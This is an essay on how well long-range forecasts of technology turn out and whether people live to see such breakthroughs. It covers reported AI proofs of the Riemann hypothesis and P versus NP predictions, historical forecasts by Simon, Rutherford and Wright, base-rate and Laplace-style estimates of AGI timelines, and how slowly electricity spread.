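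A milder version appears in *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem* (2026), which mentions only that Hilbert expected this problem to outlast the other two, not who would live to see them solved. Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, a history of the Riemann hypothesis, warns that a vast number of anecdotes about Hilbert circulate, and retells one that is openly apocryphal. In another, from the mathematician George Pólya, someone asks Hilbert what he would do if he woke after sleeping for several centuries, and Hilbert answers that he would ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That seems an odd joke for someone who expected a proof within about twenty years.

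Hilbert probably did rank the problems in this order and talk about lifetimes. The exact wording is less certain, and people would be tempted to tidy up a story with such a neat reversal.

### The forecasts that Riemann overtook

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

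Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, all the interesting zeros of Riemann's function lie on a single line, while the weaker one only requires them to be at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip around that line. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called even the weaker result a "colossal shock" and had never expected to see it proved "in my lifetime". Keating found the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking.

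Keating made the remark after the event and gave no probability, so nobody can score it. Other people had made predictions with numbers or dates beforehand.

| Forecast | When | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 |
| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | July 2026 | Riemann proved in the 2040s |
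| Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA | October 2026 | Riemann proved with AI's help, perhaps by 2050 |
| Metaculus | A week before the proof | Riemann proved in 2035 |

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven questions, the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them when the Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI solved another, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. The experts had given this event until 2040, and it happened within ten months of the report.

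The event happening doesn't make a 60 per cent forecast wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. Lower scores are better. The median expert's 60 per cent forecast scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. The quarter of experts who put the chance at 30 per cent or less score at least 0.49.

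The median expert's forecast did not suggest such speed. Assuming a constant yearly chance until it happened, 60 per cent by the end of 2040 implies about 6 per cent in the first year. Superforecasters were also surprised, having given a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone is weak evidence against the superforecasters.

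The Metaculus date needs the same care, because a median of 2035 allows for some chance of a proof in 2026. If the hazard is constant, that chance is about 1 per cent for the last seven weeks of the year. Some forecasters on the site also don't update their old answers, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Even so, the date had moved by only five to fifteen years since July, while AI solved Navier-Stokes and hundreds of lesser problems.

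AI did no better at forecasting its own success. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. The Metaculus median implies a chance nearly twenty times as high, if the hazard rate is constant over time. Mowshowitz adds that Claude, looking back, identified its biggest error as not considering why anyone would be asking.

Mathematicians expected a long wait for a reason similar to Hilbert's. Tao said in March 2026 that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof seemed to need a new kind of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. According to Mowshowitz, Tao thought in October that a proof would take something beyond current AI. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that his predicted date was 2050. It is still unclear whether the proof contains new mathematics. Keating thinks it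 uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, which mostly combined familiar ideas, but mathematicians may need years to understand it.

For most people, these errors would not have changed the answer to a lifetime question. At today's world death rates, a 40-year-old can expect to live until about 2065, so the answer would have been "yes" whether the proof came in 2026, 2035 or 2050. A 60-year-old can expect to live until about 2048, so the answer would have been "yes" for the Metaculus date and "probably not" for Tao's. An 80-year-old would have had about an even chance of living to the Metaculus date and almost no chance of living to Tao's.

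### Will anyone now alive see P versus NP settled?

The Riemann proof leaves P versus NP as the most famous open problem in mathematics, in the view of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone with the data could quickly check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every possible group. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists, meaning P ≠ NP, but they can't prove it.

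In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the Computational Complexity blog on 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he doesn't expect to see a proof that settles P versus NP in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine. Scott Aaronson, another well-known theorist, had written on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Fortnow has reason to be cautious, given his own record. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from being able to take one of his papers, fill in the missing steps and verify the proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still thinks P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

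Hilbert made the same argument about 2 to the power √2, and Tao made it about the Riemann hypothesis. It may still be right this time. Fermat's last theorem also needed new methods, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to find them. But the argument is about what a solution would have to contain, and it has been a poor guide to when one will be found.

The two theorists' predictions also have different deadlines. Fortnow is 63 and can expect to live until the mid-2040s, so he would still be right if a proof came in 2050. That date might also fit Aaronson's "not far", depending on how long he meant.

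William Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, polled theorists about the problem in 2002, 2012 and 2019. The share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61 to 83 to 88 per cent. The share who expected an answer before 2100 didn't rise as steadily, and was between half and two thirds in each poll. Most of them could have agreed with Fortnow about their own lifetimes, because a theorist who was 40 in 2019 can expect to die about 40 years before 2100. The polls were also small and self-selected, with between 100 and 152 respondents each.

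Bettors on a prediction market changed their minds much faster. In the week after the Riemann proof, they raised their estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He also thought their 16 per cent estimate for a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026 was too high.

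### Machines, fusion, flight and the atom

Predictions about machines are harder to score than predictions about proofs, but some were specific enough to check. In 1957, Herbert Simon, whose 1960 forecast about human work is discussed above, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted, among other things, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

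I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades.

Other predictions were much too cautious. Wilbur Wright recalled that in 1901 he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting useful power from transforming atoms "moonshine".

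| Forecaster, year and age | Forecast | What happened | Did the forecaster live to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957, aged 41 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | Yes, at 80 |
| Good, 1965, aged 48 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | The century ended without one | No, died in 2009 |
| Bhabha, 1955, aged 45 | Controlled fusion by 1975 | A laboratory first got more fusion energy than its lasers delivered in 2022 | No, died in 1966 |
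| Wright, 1901, aged 34 | No flight for fifty years | The brothers flew in 1903 | Yes, at 36 |
| Rutherford, 1933, aged 62 | No useful power from atoms | The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942 | No, died in 1937 |

A forecaster can get the date badly wrong and still be right that something will happen in their lifetime. Simon's chess prediction was off by 30 years, but he lived to see a computer become champion. If he had predicted only that it would happen in his lifetime, people would now cite him as a success. His prediction about theorems did worse. Before he died in 2001, computers helped to prove some important results, most famously in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, but people had supplied the strategy. AI did not clearly meet his standard until recently.

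Rutherford's mistake is the opposite kind. He was wrong about atomic power, and most people who heard the speech lived to find that out. But he died a year before the discovery of nuclear fission, so he would have been right to say that he would never see atomic power. Wright's fifty years would have ended when he was 84, so his prediction was close to saying "not in my lifetime". Although he was one of the two people best placed to know, he was proved wrong within two and a half years.

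Leaving out the date makes a forecast less likely to be wrong but much less useful. Playboy's *The Mind Of The Machine* (1968) said that nobody really doubted a computer would eventually be world chess champion, even though the computers then playing each other in California and Moscow played badly. The forecast was correct, but it would also have been correct if this had taken until 2097, so a reader who was 50 in 1968 could not tell from it whether to expect to see it happen.

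### What happens when researchers check many forecasts

A few famous cases can't show how often long-range forecasts come true. Measuring that requires a list of forecasts compiled before the results were known, and such lists are rare. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasting exercises that reached at least ten years ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts.

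He mainly found that we can learn surprisingly little from the old exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. There was usually no simple method to compare them with, such as assuming that nothing would change, and the forecasters often had no strong reason to try to be accurate. Good evidence for long-range forecasting is lacking mostly because people haven't tested it properly, so the lack doesn't show that it fails.

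Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert predictions since the 1980s, ran one of the few proper tests of long-range forecasts with three colleagues. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023) scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts gave probabilities for events within 5, 10 and 25 years, including which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods on subjects where expertise hadn't improved the shorter-range forecasts.

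Tetlock's team chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance of being right. New technology may be harder to forecast. Twenty-five years is a little longer than the average 60-year-old has left to live, but less than half of what the average 20-year-old has.

Most other evidence covers much shorter periods. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 300 days is less than 2 per cent of a 20-year-old's remaining life, and nobody has shown that the superforecasters' advantage lasts for decades. Nor has anyone shown this for AI forecasters, which had reached the level of superforecasters on a set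 of questions by July 2026.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for his 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived broadly as described and on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had.

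Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found a similar split in *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They judged 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 quite accurate overall, though those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects such as weapons. Computer chips have improved fairly steadily for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. That trend is more useful for predicting what cheaper computing will make possible than for predicting when somebody will have a new idea.

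Ratings of predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold predictions about computers, have varied widely depending on who did the rating. In a 1999 book he made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he rated 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong (see the previous section) had volunteers rate a sample of the 2009 predictions, and they judged only about 42 per cent true or weakly true. Another group of volunteers put the figure for the 2019 predictions at about 24 per cent.

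Some of the predictions that Kurzweil got wrong came true a few years late. A grader who checks whether something happened by 2019 counts those as failures, but a reader who wants to know whether they will live to see it might reasonably count them as successes. None of these gradings allows for late arrivals. They also can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because neither Kurzweil nor Kahn and Wiener gave a separate probability for each item. But if "very likely" means at least 80 per cent, the 1967 list did badly outside computing.

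### Why the famous quotations mislead

Nearly everyone who writes about technological forecasting quotes Wright or Rutherford, because a spectacularly wrong expert makes a better story than one who correctly said that something would take about forty years. Suppose 1,000 experts each predicted a date, and 700 were roughly right, 150 gave dates that were much too early and 150 gave dates that were much too late. If writers repeat one in ten of the predictions that were too late, one in fifty of those that were too early and one in a thousand of the accurate ones, about 19 predictions become famous. Fifteen of them, or roughly 80 per cent, will be from experts who were too pessimistic, compared with 15 per cent of the original group.

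The mix also depends on the subject. Because people did learn to fly, books about flight quote many who said it was impossible, while books about fusion quote many who said it was 20 years away. Someone who said in 1955 that they would never see a fusion power station, and died without seeing one, was right, but hardly anyone has a reason to look up that prediction.

Lifetime predictions also distort the record because the answer becomes "no" only when the forecaster dies. Among living forecasters, the only settled predictions are therefore about things that have arrived, so everyone who said "I'll live to see it" was right and everyone who said "I won't" was wrong. Keating is in this position. Judging living scientists by their settled predictions would make the pessimists look wrong every time, even if they were right about most of the questions still open.

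Successful predictions can mislead too. On 20 July 2026, someone using the name Myk posted a short fictional history of the near future in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026. Mathematicians did verify a proof that day. But in the same post, someone overturns Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof the following February, and scale is later discovered to be a dimension of space. With enough people posting dates, somebody was likely to get the right one.

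Matt Schwartz has a better claim to foresight. In December 2024 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. A bet at least commits both sides in advance to a date and a clear event. But we heard about this one because of how it ended, and a fair count would include all the similar bets that lost. The most reliable records are complete lists made before anyone knows the outcomes, such as Brooks's scorecard.

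## What do base rates say about one lifetime?

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. It gives an estimate that doesn't rely on anyone's feeling about a technology, which is attractive because so many predictions have been wrong. But the estimate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases someone chooses to count. For a person with 50 years left to live, that choice can change the estimated chance of seeing transformative technology from well under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

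At the world's present death rates, a person aged about 28 can expect to live another 50 years. The calculations below treat those 50 years as a fixed period, so their answers differ only because of the base rate.

### Counting big inventions

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for an invention that starts out crude, spreads through most of the economy and makes many other inventions possible. Electricity is the standard example. In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 such technologies since farming began, from domesticated plants to nanotechnology.

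Eight of the 24 technologies had appeared by the early Middle Ages. Two more came in the 15th and 16th centuries, two in the late 18th, four in the 19th and seven in the 20th. The last, nanotechnology, is listed under the 21st. In 50 years, a person would see three or four more at the 20th-century rate, but probably none at the average rate for all 11,000 years.

If inventions arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number expected in that period and e is about 2.718. The chance is 97 per cent at the 20th-century rate, where x is 3.5, and 10 per cent at the long-run rate, where x is 0.11.

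The recent rate is the better guide to the next 50 years, but the list may overstate that rate. Lean production, a way of running factories with little waste, counts for as much as writing. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships and the printing press are on the list when the screw is not. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept that the boundary is fuzzy. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, they say that the electronic computer clearly didn't qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, with no obvious date in between. They also note that some scholars accept only two or three cases since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electrification and, less certainly, information technology. A rate of three in 250 years gives a 45 per cent chance of another within 50 years.

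Most of these inventions also fall short of what people mean by "transformative" when they ask about their own lifetime. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of change. Nuclear weapons permanently changed one important area of life, electricity changed many, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the whole way people lived. The IMF (2025) compares AI with steam, electricity and computing, which would make it another general-purpose technology. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is already becoming a general-purpose technology and could also become a revolutionary one, which is rarer.

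A steady supply of general-purpose technologies doesn't guarantee another revolution. According to Mokyr, the book that lists 24 of them gives steam power only a minor role in the Industrial Revolution.

### Counting revolutions

Farming and industry are the two usual examples of change on the largest scale. Hanson (2000) counts at least three "growth modes", periods in which the world economy grew at very different speeds, and so at least two transitions. Some people add the appearance of humans as a third transition.

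Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years and have gone through two transitions in that time, an average of one every 100,000 years. At that rate, a person with 50 years left has a 0.05 per cent chance of seeing another.

Counting by years gives the 20th century the same weight as a century of the Stone Age, when a few million people were alive. Counting people may be better, since people make inventions. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022 and that 6.8 per cent of them were alive then. By contrast, a 75-year life covers less than 0.04 per cent of the time that humans have existed.

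If births continue at about the rate PRB projects up to 2050, about 6.9 billion babies will be born in the next 50 years. At a rate of two transitions per 117 billion births, the chance of another in that time is about 11 per cent, more than 200 times the chance calculated by counting years.

The total number of births is a rough estimate. PRB estimates that 55 billion of them occurred before AD 1, a period with almost no population data, and says its method may produce too low a figure. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* describes 117 billion as far too small. Doubling the total would cut the chance to about 6 per cent.

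Two cases are also too few to show whether revolutions are becoming more frequent. The wait fell from about 180,000 years before farming to about 10,000 years between farming and industry, but the number of births in each period rose from 9 billion to nearly 90 billion. About 20 billion people have been born since 1750, so judging by births, the next revolution could be a long way off.

A third method, from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Open Philanthropy, 2021), weights each year by how much technology improved. Applied to two past transitions, it gives a chance of about 1 in 130 for a modern year, or 32 per cent over 50 years.

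| What is counted | Past cases | Chance of at least one more in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, 20th century | 7 in 100 years | 97% |
| Clusters of major technologies since 1770 | 5 in about 256 years | 62% |
| General-purpose technologies, strict list | 3 in 250 years | 45% |
| Revolutions, weighted by technical progress | 2 | 32% |
| Revolutions, by births | 2 in 117 billion births | 11% |
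| General-purpose technologies since farming began | 24 in 11,000 years | 10% |
| Revolutions, by years | 2 in 200,000 years | 0.05% |

The economist Robert Ayres counted the clusters, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce his count. One cluster consists of steel, telephones and electric motors in the late 19th century.

For a technology as important as farming, the counts by births and by progress are the most reasonable, because they give more weight to periods when more people were inventing things. They suggest a chance of between a tenth and a third, but this is the chance of a revolution from any source, and it is estimated from two events.

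### What can we learn from a wait?

To estimate when a new technology will arrive, we can use how long people have tried and failed to build it. Its own base rate is zero, but the same was true of every invention until somebody made it.

Suppose you initially think a technology's hazard is equally likely to be 5 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of going 70 years without success is about 3 per cent if the hazard is 5 per cent, 49 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. After such a wait, the probabilities you give the three hazards should therefore shift from one third each to about 2, 34 and 64 per cent. A long wait is strong evidence that a problem isn't easy, but only weak evidence about whether it is hard or very hard.

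The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule of succession, which applies when every yearly hazard from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely at the start. It can be derived without calculus. The hazard is treated as a random number between 0 and 1. Each year then gets its own random number, and the technology arrives in the first year whose number is below the hazard. If it hasn't arrived after n years, the hazard must be the smallest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance that the technology hasn't arrived after n years is 1/(n + 1).

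By the same reasoning, the chance of no arrival in n + m years is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance for n years gives the chance that a technology that hasn't arrived after n years will stay away for another m:

chance of no arrival in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so they have been trying to build AGI for 70 years. For someone with 50 years left, the chance that AGI does not arrive in that time is 71/121, or 59 per cent, which leaves a 41 per cent chance of living to see it.

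A different method, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, gives almost the same figure. In 1993 he argued that, without other information, we should assume we are seeing something at a random point in its existence. The wait for AGI has lasted 70 years. It will last at least another 50 only if no more than 70/120 of it is over, and the chance of that at a random point is 58 per cent. On this assumption, the chance that AGI arrives within 50 years is 42 per cent.

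Gott recalled seeing the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and giving it a 50% chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

Laplace's rule gives 41 per cent and Gott's method gives 42, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because both rest on nearly the same assumption about how little we know. Laplace's rule treats each year as one attempt. If we treat each month as an attempt instead, it gives 41.6 per cent, and as the periods get shorter the result approaches Gott's 41.7.

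We usually know more than that. Davidson gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down after another month, because most buildings last far longer. Laplace's rule ignores this kind of knowledge when applied to AGI. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, but difficult research projects rarely succeed that fast.

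The rule also assumes that AGI will come eventually. Suppose you had thought in 1956 that there was a 20 per cent chance it never would, and otherwise followed Laplace. The rule gives only a 1 in 71 chance of 70 years without success, so by now you would be about 95 per cent sure that AGI was never coming. Your chance of seeing it in the next 50 years would fall from 41 per cent to about 2 per cent, which makes the estimate too sensitive to this assumption to be a good basis for planning a life.

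### A more realistic first year

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50 per cent chance of success in the first year with a lower one. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance in the year after n failures is 1/(N + n). With N = 300, this is the same as applying Laplace's rule to someone who had already watched 298 years of failure before 1956. The formula for a longer period becomes:

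chance of no arrival in the next m years = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

A person with 50 years left has a 369/419, or 88 per cent, chance of not seeing AGI, and so a 12 per cent chance of living to see it. Counting each failure double, which Davidson also considers reasonable, would reduce the 12 per cent to 10. Assuming instead that in 1956 there was a 20 per cent chance AGI would never come would reduce it to 9, a far smaller drop than under Laplace's rule.

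| Years left | First-year chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 25 | 26% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 | 41% | 23% | 12% | 4% |
| 75 | 51% | 31% | 17% | 7% |

The first-year chance clearly matters a great deal, and Davidson has to get it from reference classes too. He uses four.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of its value |
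|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 at the least; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

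Davidson lists 11 successful efforts in the reference class he values most, and they took a median of 75 years. The list omits fields that failed, so he uses a lower probability of success than it implies. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

This method also implies that the 70 years of failure since 1956 should worry an optimist only a little. If the yearly chance of AGI began at 1/300, failure has lowered it only to 1/370. Somebody who considers AGI very unlikely in the next few decades must therefore have a reason besides past failure, such as having believed from the start that it would take centuries.

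Moving the start date has little effect if the first-year chance is 1/300. Some people would start the count in about 2000, when researchers could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's. That raises our 28-year-old's chance only from 12 to 13 per cent, although under Laplace's rule it rises from 41 to 65. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would reduce the chance to 0.7 per cent, but it would treat a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 shrink to the equivalent of between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the chance is 8 or 9 per cent.

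### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing fast. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of an attempt: a 1 per cent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done, and a 1 per cent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because discoveries tend to get harder, so a field needs ever more work to make the same progress.

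The number of AI papers was growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for the US research workforce as a whole. Those rates amount to about ten attempts a year in AI and about four in a typical field. Computing power was growing even faster, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on them. Each definition gave a different chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

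| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30 per cent and kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which the failure to build AGI by 2020 was surprising. The result, published in March 2021, was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. More cautious assumptions gave 1 per cent, and bolder ones gave 18 per cent.

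In one set of Davidson's calculations, the figure rose from 4.2 per cent if AGI needs a single breakthrough to 6.9 per cent if it needs 100 independent ones. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years about the same in both cases. Needing many breakthroughs makes early success less likely, so more of that chance has to fall in later decades, including the ones ahead of us.

The 8 per cent estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson calculated in advance that it would drop to 4.6 per cent if nobody had built AGI by 2025, largely because less time would be left before 2036. Nobody had built it by then under his demanding definition, which requires software to do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

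His longer-range figures are more useful for a lifetime question. Karnofsky reports them in *AI Timelines* as 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Our 28-year-old's 50 years end in 2076, which puts the chance at about 16 per cent, somewhat above the 12 per cent from counting years.

### Would it be too much of a coincidence?

Some people distrust any forecast that puts a revolution in their own lifetime, because it would make their own time unusually important. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a careful version of this argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* He asks whether this is the most influential time ever, when an extra person or pound could do the most for the long-term future. He argues that before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as if we had been picked at random from everyone who will ever live. If humanity has a long future, nearly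 all of those people live outside the most influential time. We would therefore need very strong evidence to conclude that we live in it, and people easily fool themselves about their own importance.

Holden Karnofsky, who was joint head of Open Philanthropy, put numbers on a similar argument in *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* before replying to it. He notes that humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky still gives this century a 15 to 30 per cent chance of being the most important.

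Karnofsky replies that we already know this isn't a typical century. If civilisation has billions of years ahead, we are living very near its beginning, when choices could affect everything that follows. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and growth at today's rate can't continue for more than about another 80 centuries. People have also only just started trying to build AI. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to expect humanity to start spreading permanently through the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate and that other evidence has to make up the difference.

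MacAskill's argument works well against the claim that this is the most important century in history, but expecting a transformative technology within one lifetime is a much weaker claim. Any number of centuries can contain such a technology, even though only one can be the most important. Farming and industry both changed the world, though at most one can have been the most important event in history. So someone can fully accept MacAskill's argument and still expect to see AGI.

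The argument also depends on how many people are still to come. Suppose future births equal the 117 billion so far. This century will have about 14 billion births, or 6 per cent of the total, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The odds become tiny only if the number of future births is vast, as Karnofsky himself believes it could be.

Karnofsky's facts about growth are good evidence that we live in an unusual era, but they point to a period of several centuries rather than to this century. Someone could have cited most of them in 1900, and a 28-year-old who did so would probably have died before anyone built a computer that could hold a conversation. The facts also don't show which technology will come next.

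Good enough evidence can overcome very low starting odds. A lottery winner has beaten odds of millions to one, and can be fairly sure of it after checking the ticket twice, because two mistakes that both show a win are even less likely than winning. Feeling that one's own time is special is weak evidence, because people in ordinary times often feel the same. About one American in ten expected civilisation to end by 1990. A good reason to think this century is different has to be one that people in most other centuries couldn't have given.

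### When should other evidence count for more?

Davidson's estimate describes what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only an annual report on the size of the AI field and whether it had built AGI. He left out what AI systems can do and meant the result as a starting point.

For some technologies, counting past failures isn't even a useful starting point. If progress is steady and measurable, as with the number of transistors on a chip, extending the trend works better. Some events would also give long notice. Settling a large population on Mars would take years of visible preparation, so a person with two years left to live can rule it out whatever the base rate. When similar projects have all taken about the same time, their typical length is a better guide than Davidson's formula, which spreads the probability over centuries.

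Evidence should change the estimate in proportion to how much more likely we would be to see it if the technology were close than if it were far away. A cancer treatment that works in mice should change the estimate only a little, because most such treatments later fail in people. A result that only a nearly finished technology could produce should change it far more than another year of waiting.

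Karnofsky started from Davidson's 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 and, after looking at AI itself, arrived at about two thirds for a similar kind of transformative AI. That moves the odds from 4 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be eight times as likely in a world where such AI comes this century as in one where it doesn't. Someone who came out of isolation today and found machines writing software and doing original mathematics could easily think the evidence was that strong.

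By contrast, a starting chance of 0.05 per cent would need evidence about 4,000 times as likely in one world as in the other to reach the same two thirds. Someone who starts there should spend more time questioning the reference class than looking for evidence, since counting births instead of years raises the starting chance to 11 per cent.

A base rate also stops working when the way people make discoveries changes. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170 a year, came from a time when people had to find the proofs themselves. It would have been a bad guide to 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

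## Does living to see an invention mean living through its effects?

The probabilities so far count people as seeing a technology if they are alive on the day it arrives. Many of them die before it changes how they live, because the diffusion lag between a first working version and wide use can last decades.

### Electric motors and electric light

Electricity is the standard example of a long wait between an invention and its effects. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces its use in American manufacturing from 1883, when a motor probably first drove a factory machine. Electricity overtook steam as the main source of factory power by about 1920, and by 1929 motors made up 78 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year afterwards.

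Someone who was 30 in 1883 would have been 66 when that faster growth began and 76 in 1929. At 2024 death rates, about 70 per cent of American 30-year-olds would reach 76, but far fewer did at the time.

The motors worked well long before 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that ran the length of the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines. The shafts turned all day, however many machines were in use. At first, owners replaced only the engine with a motor. In 1895, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had one motor driving 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and then gave one to each machine. Owners could then arrange machines to suit the work instead of lining them up under a shaft.

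The economic historian Paul David (1990) joked that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric motors "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In passages quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), David explains that owners could not profitably scrap factories that still worked. He adds that the country needed architects and engineers who knew how to design electrified factories, which they learned by building them.

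Homes were also slow to adopt electric light. In 1899, twenty years after Edison's light bulb, 3 per cent of American homes had it. The share reached half in the 1920s, when someone aged 30 in 1879 would have been in their seventies.

### Wages in early industrial Britain

In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented his water frame, which spun cotton, and James Watt patented his improved steam engine. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds that the buying power of British workers' earnings rose by only about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820. For a worker who was 30 in 1770 and lived to 80, that was a gain of about 0.2 per cent a year, too small to notice.
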